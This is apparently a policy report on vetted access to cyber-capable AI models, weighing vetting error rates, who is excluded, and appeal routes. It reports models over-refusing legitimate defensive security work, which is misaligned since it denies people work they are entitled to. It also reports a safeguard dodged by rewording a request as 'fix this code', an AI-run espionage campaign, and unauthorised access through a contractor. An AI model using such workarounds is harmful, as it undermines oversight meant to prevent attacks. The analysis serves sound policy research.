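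Fixes were also scarce across the wider programme. By October, Glasswing partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws and released more than 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws would have been fixed, but one patch can fix several. The partner data came from only 33 organisations.

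There is some evidence that access itself led companies to disclose more flaws. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large American companies in Glasswing. After receiving Mythos Preview, these companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies that could not get the model. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese companies. The smaller figure is probably more reliable because those 26 companies were more similar to the ones in Glasswing. But Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and they may have been increasing their security work anyway.

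Defenders did not always need a restricted model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, companies used the generally available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this was faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. The delay seems to have helped organisations with staff who could find and fix flaws the most. A volunteer maintainer with hundreds of unread reports probably needs help with fixes more than another few months of restriction.

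### What an identity check can establish

Checking a passport and a live selfie can confirm an applicant's identity and may deter someone who wants to stay anonymous, but it does not establish what the applicant intends to do.

State-backed spies are probably the hardest attackers to screen out. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy with a large government security business, describes it as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen adds that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

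The GTG-1002 campaign came before either company's tiered programme, so it is not an example of vetting failing. But it shows that well-organised groups want AI for attacks, and such a group could prepare for an application by registering a testing firm, hiring people with genuine certificates, and doing a year of honest work for real clients. It could then meet Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access with true documents.

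Building a convincing firm would be much harder for a small extortion gang, so vetting sorts attackers partly by their money and patience. This is useful because the attackers who can't build such a firm may also be those who depend most on a model for technical skill. But the few who get through are likely to be unusually capable, so stopping 90% of attackers may prevent much less than 90% of the harm. For example, if vetting stops 90 attackers who would each do one unit of harm and admits ten who each do five, it prevents 90 of 140 units, or 64%.

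Attackers can also get access without applying. In April, a small group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group still had access about two weeks later. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the access itself. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

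If the report is right, even the strictest review of Glasswing's applicants would not have helped, because nobody in the group had to apply. Anthropic would have needed tighter control over its contractors and better detection of unfamiliar users. Stricter review would also not prevent misuse through stolen accounts or by dishonest employees at approved organisations. Each approved organisation adds people who could misuse the access, which is a reason to limit both the number of organisations and the number of users at each.

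### When almost all refusals are mistakes

Even accurate vetting can refuse far more defenders than attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. If vetting stops 90 of the attackers but also refuses 5% of the legitimate applicants, it turns away 4,995 legitimate applicants and still admits 10 attackers.

Vetting lets in ten attackers and refuses 5,085 people, of whom 4,995, or about 98%, are legitimate. Attackers are so rare among the applicants that even a small error rate for legitimate applicants produces many more wrongful refusals than correct ones. Vetting still reduces the share of attackers among people with access from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

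The vetting may still be worthwhile even though about 98% of the applicants it refuses are legitimate, because an attack may do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. It refuses 55.5 legitimate applicants for each attacker it stops (4,995 ÷ 90), so it prevents more harm than it causes only if the average attacker stopped would have done more than 55.5 times the harm of one wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal cost $2,000 in lost work, for example, the average attacker would have to do more than $111,000 of damage.

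In general, this break-even ratio is *f*(1 − *p*) / *sp*, where *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *s* is the share of attackers whom vetting stops, and *f* is the share of legitimate applicants it refuses. The table uses different assumptions but keeps the total at 100,000 applicants.

| Assumption changed | Attackers admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Legitimate share of refusals | Break-even ratio |
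|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4,995 | 98.2% | 55.5 |
| 1,000 applicants are malicious | 100 | 4,950 | 84.6% | 5.5 |
| Only 10 applicants are malicious | 1 | 5,000 | 99.8% | 555.5 |
| Vetting stops only half the attackers | 50 | 4,995 | 99.0% | 99.9 |
| Vetting refuses 1% of legitimate applicants | 10 | 999 | 91.7% | 11.1 |
| Vetting stops 99 attackers but refuses 20% of legitimate applicants | 1 | 19,980 | 99.5% | 201.8 |
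| Every refused applicant gets an independent second review | 19 | 250 | 75.5% | 3.1 |

Whether vetting is worthwhile depends heavily on how many attackers apply. If the number is ten times higher, vetting is worthwhile even when an attack is only six times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, but if it is ten times lower, an attack has to be more than 555 times as harmful. A gatekeeper therefore needs to know roughly how many attackers apply to tell whether its refusals do more good than harm.

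As vetting gets stricter, the number of legitimate applicants refused for each additional attacker stopped also rises quickly. Moving from the original example to the version that stops 99 attackers catches nine more but refuses 14,985 more legitimate applicants, or 1,665 per additional attacker. The average in the table is only about 202, but a gatekeeper deciding whether to tighten its rules should look at the larger figure.

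The last row shows how much a second review could do if a new reviewer made the same proportion of mistakes, independently of the first. It would admit 4,745 more legitimate applicants and nine more attackers, or about 527 legitimate applicants for each attacker. Real reviews are unlikely to be this independent. If the second reviewer reads the same file and applies the same rules, most applicants will get the same answer. Repeated attempts also help attackers. With a 10% chance each time, about 41 of the 100 attackers would get in within five independent attempts.

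Vetting prevents only the harm that a restricted model makes possible beyond what attackers can already do with open-weight models. If a refused attacker could still do half the damage with an open model, the attacker's total potential harm would have to be 111 times that of a wrongful refusal to justify vetting, instead of 55. If the open model allowed 80% of the damage, the figure would be about 278. A refused defender can use the open model too, which makes the refusal less harmful and brings the figure back down. As open models approach the restricted one, vetting prevents less harm and does less harm to refused defenders, but it still costs as much to run.

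This favours different rules for different tiers. An attacker probably gains little from using AI to sort bug reports, so a high rate of wrongful refusal is hard to justify for that tier. One attacker using AI to develop exploits could do a great deal of harm, so a higher rate might be acceptable there. The hospital engineer's request falls under the stricter rules even though she only wants to check her own server.

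The example leaves out attackers who never apply because they expect to fail or don't want to show identification. Deterring them is a benefit of vetting, although they don't appear among the refused applicants. The example also leaves out honest people put off by the paperwork, and the time that all 100,000 applicants spend on it. A developer that monitors use may also catch some of the ten admitted attackers before they do much damage.

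### Which figures gatekeepers would have to publish

To apply this reasoning to a real programme, outsiders would need the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each access tier. These figures should be separate for individuals, small firms and large organisations, since a low overall refusal rate could hide a high one for individuals. Gatekeepers should also publish how many refused applicants reapplied, how many were then approved, and whether that was because they supplied new evidence or because the original decision was wrong.

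A gatekeeper could estimate how many of its refusals are mistakes by having someone else investigate a random sample of them much more thoroughly. Counting only successful reapplications would miss legitimate applicants who give up. If 400 of 500 sampled applicants proved to be legitimate, about 80% of all refusals would probably be mistakes. The gatekeeper could then use that percentage and the number of approvals to estimate how often it refuses legitimate applicants.

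The share of attackers that vetting stops is harder to measure. A gatekeeper can count the approved users it later removes for confirmed misuse, but a low count might mean either that vetting worked or that monitoring failed. An outside team could help by submitting applications from fictitious firms, with the gatekeeper's consent but without the reviewers' knowledge, and recording how many got through. The team would have to include well-prepared firms as well as clumsy ones, or the results would make vetting look better than it is.

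Gatekeepers would also need to report how much harm approved users did, and how much of it those users could have done with an open-weight model. This would be an estimate, but even a wide range would be more informative than the number of removed accounts. Gatekeepers could publish totals for all these measures without revealing the details an attacker could use, namely which checks caught the test applicants.

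Waiting times should be published alongside the error rates. An applicant approved after two months has lost half of a four-month head start but would count as a success in the published figures.

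## Who is excluded, and what their exclusion costs

Neither company has published full admission and refusal figures for its programme. Even those figures would miss many excluded people. A self-employed tester who reads that a tier is open only to organisations has no reason to apply, and neither does a researcher who refuses to show a passport to an AI company. The published rules are a better guide to who is excluded, because they show what access a particular applicant could get and what would stop them getting more.

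### Five applicants

The table applies the rules of early December 2026 to five invented applicants, all of them honest.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main obstacle to developing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with no public record | Possibly Defense Access | Daybreak Blue, from age 18 | Neither company takes applications from individuals |
| Solo bug bounty hunter | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | The same rule, unless the hunter forms a business |
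| Self-employed penetration tester | Defense Access, with a separate approval for client work | Daybreak Blue; a registered business may request Red | Anthropic wants independent proof or a second certified tester |
| Two-person firm, four months old | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue; may request Red | Anthropic wants independent proof or a year's registration |
| Open-source maintainer outside the United States | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue, if OpenAI offers it in the region | Neither company takes applications from individuals |

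The student may or may not get into Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic asks individuals for identification and a description of their security work, and does not list a public record as a requirement. But Reuters, in an October report published by Claims Journal, described the eligible researchers as those "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". If reviewers look for a record, the student might find out only by being refused.

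A university can also apply to Anthropic as an organisation. Defense Access has no default limit on users, so one approval could cover a whole security class, perhaps working on practice machines that the university owns. But the student can't start this process, because an owner or administrator of the university's account has to apply and attest to its security controls.

An adult student would probably need a personal OpenAI account, because the security setting that OpenAI requires of individuals is not available on accounts that an organisation manages or whose email domain an organisation has claimed.

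The bug bounty hunter is better placed, because Anthropic names bounty hunters among the people Defense Access is for, and a public bounty profile can support an application. With that access, the hunter may use Claude to validate a flaw but not to develop an exploit. This limit depends more on legal form than on skill. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit in its own name, and Anthropic's list of evidence sets no minimum staff size. The hunter could therefore register a company, have the next CVE entry credit that company, and apply again.

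That application might still fail, and the hunter, who works alone, would have to attest to background checks on themselves. Hunters who mostly test companies' websites have a further problem, because many website flaws never get a CVE entry.

Self-employed testers need Red Team Access, plus separate approval for client work. Anthropic requires applicants without independent proof, such as a CVE credit or an accreditation, to have at least two certified testers. A sole tester cannot meet this condition without finding a partner, even with every certificate on Anthropic's list. Freelancing for an approved firm is also difficult, because the firm can add only people on the team it named in its application.

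OpenAI's access decisions are harder to predict. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks organisations for a complete application and a willingness to answer further questions, but states no minimum size or age. A one-person business might therefore get into Red, but its owner has little basis for estimating the chances.

The two-person firm can get Defense Access while it is still new. To get Red Team Access without independent proof, it must have been registered for a year. A four-month-old firm would therefore have to wait eight more months. AISI found open-weight models trailing closed ones by four to seven months, so by the time the firm qualifies, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as the one it was waiting for.

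The open-source maintainer fits Anthropic's rules best. Defense Access covers validating reported flaws, which maintainers need to do when they doubt a report, and the tier's published conditions don't bar anyone by nationality. This seems to be an improvement on September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, stating that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it. The October programme includes that model in every tier.

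### What it costs to qualify

The cheapest requirement is OpenAI's hardware key. OpenAI and the manufacturer Yubico offered a pair for $68, about half the retail price, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational*. OpenAI says the discount may be available to eligible users in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, so a maintainer in Brazil or India might pay the full price of about $136, plus shipping and import tax. But Daybreak requires only one key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* notes that it can come from another manufacturer.

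Individuals also need a paid plan with either company. Anthropic's Pro subscribers must also buy usage credits to use a Mythos model. On the more expensive Max and Ultra plans, subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined.

Certificates cost much more. The OSCP, which Anthropic accepts, ends in a practical exam lasting almost 24 hours. OffSec, which runs it, charged about $1,750 in 2025 for the course and one attempt. Two founders without certificates would have paid about $3,500, plus the price of any retakes. They would also lose weeks or months of paid work while they studied. Established testers often have a certificate already because clients ask for one, so this cost falls mostly on newcomers and the self-taught.

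None of the five applicants needs a formal security audit. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor examines how a company's controls worked over several months, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Anthropic accepts this report as evidence from in-house red teams, but a team can instead show, for example, that its employer has run a paid bug bounty for at least 12 months.

A CVE credit involves no fees and replaces the year of registration, the two certificates and the client reference. It may be the quickest way in for a skilled firm, although no firm can plan when it will find a flaw. This route also favours people who look for new vulnerabilities over those who check clients' networks for known ones, though both kinds of work are equally legitimate.

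Applicants cannot buy a year of trading history, and individuals cannot pay to enter a tier reserved for organisations. The waiting period prevents a criminal from registering a company one day and applying the next, but every honest new firm without independent proof has to wait too. Anthropic could spare some of these firms the wait by accepting a founder's earlier work for another firm, confirmed by that firm, instead of a year of trading history.

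### Researchers who stay away

Some researchers could qualify for vetted access but prefer not to seek it. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that buys zero-day exploits, finds the vetted programmes infantilising, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). His team uses the leading models to work out how programs function, but he prefers models on his own machines for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, because a sensitive flaw might leak from the cloud or end up in training data.

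Stagno has an unusually strong interest in secrecy, because an exploit loses much of its value once someone else knows the flaw. Bounty hunters who have found unreported flaws and testers who have promised clients confidentiality have similar concerns. OpenAI partly addresses them. Clauday reports that the security setting required for Daybreak automatically opts users out of model training, though opting out does not stop a company from storing the conversation. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations hold the data themselves, but this probably won't help a solo researcher.

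Other people avoid security questions because they fear punishment. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from no later than August 2026, one user whose verification had failed worried that asking ChatGPT anything related to security might get the account banned. Another had gotten a refund and switched to a different service. These are two anecdotes, and neither user reported a ban. But someone who stops asking triggers no more refusals, so a company that counts blocked requests would not notice the loss.

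### Accounts of being blocked

The most detailed complaints are anecdotes from people who ran into the safeguards during ordinary work. People with a problem are more likely to write about it than people whose application went smoothly, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

Helton, the red teamer whom Anthropic approved within days in April 2026, first triggered the safeguards on Opus 4.7 when he asked Claude Code about new configuration options for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. He was looking for interesting patterns in the options, not attacking anyone, but he got an error message that labeled his request "violative cyber content" and suggested switching to an older model. Someone in his position can still apply for approval, and Anthropic now aims to decide within two days.

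In May, the owner of AppSec Santa, a one-person research practice, described asking Claude to help analyse a worm that had infected a password manager's command-line tool. The worm checked victims' computers for active logins to AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, which refused to discuss the worm. The owner applied to Anthropic at noon, naming the practice and citing published articles about the worm, and received approval at 3:27 pm. Claude then answered the same question. Defense Access now expressly covers malware analysis, so the October rules resolve this complaint for anyone granted access.

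Having published work under a public name may have made the owner's application easy. The owner suspected that Anthropic looked for this in its first applicants. A student analysing the same worm for a dissertation might have had an equally good reason for access but no articles to cite.

Fable 5 drew new complaints in June. In *16th June 2026*, Willison (2026) relayed Katie Moussouris's account of the test that preceded the government's directive. Researchers gave several models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked them to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, it helped, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. If the account is right, the safeguard blocked an honest description of defensive work but could be avoided by leaving out the word "security".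 Stamos, who organised the letter against the directive, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief cited Anthropic's reported false-positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but found in their own tests that far more legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards. Terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" often caused the system to pass the question to Opus 4.8. Both figures could be accurate, because a rate that is low across all requests can be very high for people who write about vulnerabilities all day. The rate for those people is the one that matters for security work. Another complaint from June, reposted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, describes a switch to Opus 4.8 during software security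 research, but gives too little detail to judge whether the switch was a mistake.

The later rules only partly address these complaints. When Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often than the old one. Anthropic's October programme does not list Fable, but people who pass vetting can use Mythos, which has the same underlying model, with fewer restrictions.

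By late July, some researchers had begun to move to open-weight models. Begeek reported that Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker found Anthropic's tools almost useless outside its programme once they detected security work. The October tiers would help the second researcher more than Thompson, whose complaint was partly about the programmes themselves. Anthropic still warns approved users that its tools may refuse some permitted work.

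### Failed identity checks

Other complaints on OpenAI's forum come from people who were turned away at verification, before any prompt could be refused. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success* (July 2026 or earlier), a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly but OpenAI had refused them as an individual, even though Persona, OpenAI's identity checker, had accepted their documents. A colleague on the same team got in after several tries on different devices. The researcher suspected that first applying through the form for organisations had triggered a bug.

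In the thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* (Alenezi), a bug bounty hunter in Saudi Arabia reported trying about ten times by August to verify with a national ID card and a passport. A user in South Korea reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph an ID card, after which the system rejected the account before checking any document. That user later obtained a passport with an electronic chip but could not submit it. The users wrote that both countries were on OpenAI's general list of supported places. Another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but not on an iPhone, so a technical fault seems at least as likely as a decision based on nationality.

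In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, again from August or earlier, a user approved in April could not add the newly required security setting to a work account. OpenAI's support staff suggested using a personal account. The user created one, passed the identity check, and got the message that the account was ineligible.

OpenAI now allows some retries, but that does not help the South Korean user unless the system lets them start again. The employee with the unsuitable work account would face the same obstacle under the current rules, unless their employer applied for access as an organisation.

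### Whether admission resembles joining a guild

Established members of traditional guilds decided who could practise a trade. Some critics see something similar in the access programmes. In August, The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* described OpenAI's specialised security model as available only to "those in the inner circle". In Begeek's article, Mark Dowd, a well-known vulnerability researcher, objected to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in security.

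The comparison fits Anthropic's Red Team tier fairly well. Accepted proofs include full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams in which existing members sponsor new ones, and accreditation by CREST, whose members are testing firms. A newcomer who relies on either needs the approval of established organisations, some of which may be competitors.

It fits the lower tiers less well. Defense Access doesn't require anyone to vouch for an applicant, so a maintainer can join without knowing anyone in the industry. Even in the Red Team tier, a CVE credit depends on finding a vulnerability, which an unknown firm can do as well as a famous one. Anthropic could weaken the resemblance further by letting individuals use a CVE credit the way firms do.

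### Who finds vulnerabilities

Whether this exclusion damages security depends partly on how many flaws outsiders find. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) measured this for Chrome and Firefox. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 in 190 bounties for flaws in Firefox. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Finifter and his colleagues judged that the cost of both programmes compared well with that of hiring full-time researchers.

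Not everyone who earned a bounty in the study worked alone, and some may have had jobs at companies that would now qualify for Red Team Access. The study also predates AI models that can search code for flaws. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the number of bounties it paid during the three years of the study. A well-resourced company with access to a restricted model may therefore need outside researchers less than it once did.

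*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) analysed public bounty programmes and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls quickly. Bounty organisers therefore want as many researchers as possible, since each brings different expertise. If the same pattern holds for researchers who use AI, giving a tenth person access would often reveal more flaws than giving the first nine more time.

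Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, made a similar argument about Project Glasswing. He wrote that fifty companies "cannot substitute for the distributed expertise of the entire research community". He thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but would inevitably miss things, and that people who had no say would be harmed when it missed a flaw in a hospital's software. His argument was strongest in April, when Anthropic shared the model with only about 50 partners. Defense Access has since given individuals much of that capability, but not exploit development.

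Without an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, a bug hunter may send the maintainer a weaker report. A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports is likely to deal with it last or dismiss it.

But more reports are not always useful. By November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic's own project had reported to them. Where maintainers are already overwhelmed, admitting another thousand bug hunters might add very little security. It does more harm to exclude a maintainer who would write fixes, or someone who studies software that large companies ignore, such as the control system of an old medical device or an accounting program used in only one country. A gatekeeper could therefore give priority to applicants who work on neglected software or who supply a tested fix with each report.

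### How newcomers enter the field

Many security researchers begin by practising on their own, reporting a few flaws, and using those reports to find work. Restricted access can make this harder because the higher tiers favour people who have already found flaws, and those with access can find new ones faster.

Bug bounties make the second problem worse because they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose a company's website has ten flaws. A researcher at an approved firm uses a restricted model to find and report eight on the first day. A student without the model finds five by the end of the week. If the student's five are a random selection of the ten, four will be duplicates on average. The student would then be paid for one flaw instead of five and would have one credit to show an employer. The student could do even worse, because beginners tend to find the easiest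 flaws, which the approved researcher is also most likely to find.

Experienced researchers would have some advantage over newcomers even if everyone had the same model, because they would use it better. A student can run an open-weight model that is only months behind the restricted ones, and might learn more by writing an exploit by hand than by asking for one. So restriction probably slows newcomers down more than it shuts them out. It would do more harm if employers began to expect experience with restricted models, since graduates could get that experience only by already having a job at an approved organisation.

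No study has yet measured whether fewer people are entering the field. Bounty platforms could compare their number of first-time reporters before and after April 2026, and the share of those reporters' submissions that were duplicates. A fall in first-time reporters would not prove that restricted access was the cause, because public AI models may also be removing easy flaws, but a steady number would make the worry less pressing.

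### A safe harbour for independent research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addressed a related problem facing people who test the AI models themselves, for example by trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. Such tests can violate a company's terms, so a researcher acting in good faith might lose an account or face a lawsuit. The company's own programmes for approved researchers did not solve this, because the company could choose researchers it liked.

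They proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent way to appeal against a suspension.

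This would help the forum user who was afraid of a ban. It would do less for a bounty hunter who needs an exploit, because the model could still refuse the request even if asking carried no punishment. The proposal's idea of outside approval is more useful here. If a university could vouch for a student, for example, the student would not need a record of published vulnerabilities, and Anthropic would have a responsible institution to contact if something went wrong.

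AI companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Under their disclosure policies, OpenAI and Anthropic offer some protection to people who report flaws in the companies' own systems, and their cyber programmes approve some research in advance. But the companies still make these decisions themselves. In October 2026, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access to models, and protection from sanctions by AI companies, which suggests that many still did not feel safe. Reuters reported at about the same time that Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new outside evaluators. OpenAI said it did not insist on editing the whole text but usually removed confidential information.

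### The companies' replies

Anthropic and OpenAI can reasonably answer that they have not overlooked individuals, since both have a tier for them. Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold in April that the company had to help everyone who needed cyber defence and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50". Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, and AppSec Santa's approval took less than four hours. For a researcher who mainly analyses malware or validates flaws, the delay may be too short to matter.

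OpenAI's tier has lost relative value, however. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered approved users fewer restrictions on GPT-5.5, then its default model, and claimed that this was enough for the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. In late November, Daybreak Blue users still got fewer refusals on that model and several later ones, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. An individual approved in June might therefore have kept the same status but fallen further behind organisations with Red. Extending Blue to the newer models, as OpenAI plans to do for Astra, would answer much of this objection.

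Both companies also offer funding. Anthropic announced a fund in August with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, including by fixing flaws in widely used projects. The fund addresses the shortage of people to write fixes, which may matter more than the lack of access. But Anthropic planned to begin with a small number of larger grants to organisations, so a maintainer working alone would benefit only if one of those organisations chose to help their project. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure to express interest directly, but doesn't guarantee them funding or access to a model.

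The companies' best reply would be to say how many people they have admitted. In April, OpenAI planned to expand its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. That was a target, and it doesn't show how many people applied, how many OpenAI refused, or how many approved users later lost access because they had no suitable hardware key.

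## What a refused applicant can do under present rules and law

Suppose a solo researcher who lives on bug bounties applies to Anthropic and OpenAI for the tiers open to individuals, and both refuse her. She can reapply, but neither company's rules for cyber access guarantee an appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker. She has little recourse under American law against a private company acting alone. She would have better, though largely untested, arguments if she lived in the European Union and software had made the decision, or if she could prove that US officials were responsible for the refusal. An existing Anthropic customer, not a refused applicant, filed the lawsuit that followed June's export directive.

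### Complaints inside the companies

Anthropic's advice on reapplying points to some mistakes that a refused applicant can easily correct. She may have applied from the wrong account, chosen business instead of individual verification, or linked to a bounty profile that isn't public. The name on her evidence must also match the name she is verifying, so a bounty hunter who publishes under a pseudonym could fail this check. Fixing the mistake may get her approved, but Anthropic doesn't promise that a different person will read the new application, and nobody has to decide whether the earlier refusal was wrong.

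Approved users can dispute a blocked request by filling out a form. This comes closer to an appeal, because a person reviews the automated block, but Anthropic does not promise to lift it.

Anthropic has a fuller process for people it bans from Claude altogether. A banned user logs in and fills out a form, and the company's Safeguards team investigates. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly 11% of appeals succeeded. The researcher cannot use this process because her account is in good standing.

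At OpenAI, she may be able to repeat the identity check, but support staff cannot change the result. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user tried to regain approval lost when a paid plan lapsed. OpenAI's email had said to contact support about any error, but support replied that it could not override the result. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, another user reported losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of OpenAI's own verification error. The user reapplied as instructed and got a message that the account might be ineligible, which support called a "definitive eligibility result". OpenAI may have had a good reason for the new result, but the user could not find out what it was.

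OpenAI accepts appeals against penalties for what a user has written or done. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI "may reassess" such a decision and will reverse it if the appeal succeeds. A failed identity check isn't such a penalty. It is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI reviews appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reported losing an account after pasting in the résumés of penetration testers. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter and said it would consider no more requests.

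| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Is it an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reapplying to Anthropic | Refused applicants, after seven days | Anthropic, on a new application | No |
| Anthropic's form for blocked requests | Approved users | Staff reviewing an automated block | Only if they can lift the block |
| Anthropic's form for banned accounts | Banned users | The Safeguards team | Yes, if software or a different person imposed the ban |
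| Repeating OpenAI's identity check | Applicants to whom the system offers another attempt | The same verification process | No |
| OpenAI support | Any user | Staff who cannot change the result | No |
| OpenAI's enforcement appeal | Users penalised for content or activity | OpenAI | Yes, if someone new reviews the decision |

### What the contracts promise

To sue for breach of contract, the researcher would have to identify a promise that the company broke, and neither company promises to admit everyone who meets its published conditions. If she pays for Claude as an individual, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply. They let Anthropic suspend or end her access at any time without notice, unless it has agreed otherwise, and they disclaim liability for doing so. They cap damages at $100 or what she paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. On a plan costing $20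 a month, the cap would be $120.

In California, where both companies are based, every contract includes an implied duty of good faith, which limits how a company may use its discretion. But in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a landlord did not breach this duty by doing what the lease expressly allowed. The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim that Anthropic should have admitted her. An approved user whom Anthropic later removed might have a stronger claim, because the user could argue that no policy violation justified the removal. Anthropic would point to the words "sole discretion" in its rules.

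Discrimination law limits the companies' freedom to choose. Federal law bars racial discrimination in making contracts, and California's Unruh Act also covers national origin and citizenship. The researcher would need evidence that she was refused because of her race, national origin or citizenship. A rule that Daybreak is unavailable in her region would not be enough by itself, because it applies to everyone there.

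OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are more generous. OpenAI may restrict or end a user's access on listed grounds, such as a risk of harm, but it must act "reasonably and objectively", and the user can take a dispute to local courts. These terms could help a European who had Blue and lost it. They are less useful to a new applicant, because a refusal leaves that person's existing access unchanged.

Even the European who lost Blue may not benefit if she earns money from her research. A separate part of the terms takes precedence for business use. It applies California law, requires claims to be brought in San Francisco courts, and caps damages at $100 or a year's payments for the service, whichever is greater. Hunting for bug bounties looks like business use, so a researcher in Poland might have to sue in California.

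### Antitrust law and Silver's telephone wires

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and would not sell its rival lift tickets even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said that *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

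The exception fits the researcher badly because she is a customer, not a competitor. A vendor whose scanner competes with Claude Security would have a better argument if Anthropic had once supplied the vendor and then stopped. The vendor would still have to prove that Anthropic has monopoly power, which is difficult while OpenAI sells a comparable model.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) looks more promising at first. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the exchange but relied on private telephone wires to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the wires. It gave Silver no warning or hearing and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled for him, treating the disconnection as a group boycott, an agreement among businesses not to deal with someone, which antitrust law would normally forbid. The exchange's legal duty to police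 its members might have excused the boycott, but not when the exchange had denied Silver a chance to answer.

Like Silver, the researcher has lost something useful to her work and cannot learn why. But Silver's opponents acted together, whereas Anthropic decided on its own. Similar rules at OpenAI don't prove an agreement, since two companies can independently decide that individuals are risky. The Supreme Court also narrowed Silver's case in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), holding that a buying cooperative did not break the law merely by expelling a member without a hearing.

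*Silver* would matter more if the companies agreed to refuse anyone whom one of them had refused. The researcher could then point to joint action, and a court would ask how much market power the companies had and whether safety justified the agreement. An independent vetting body run by developers or testing firms would face the same questions. Giving applicants a fair hearing would help such a body defend its decisions, though under *Northwest*, antitrust law doesn't always require one.

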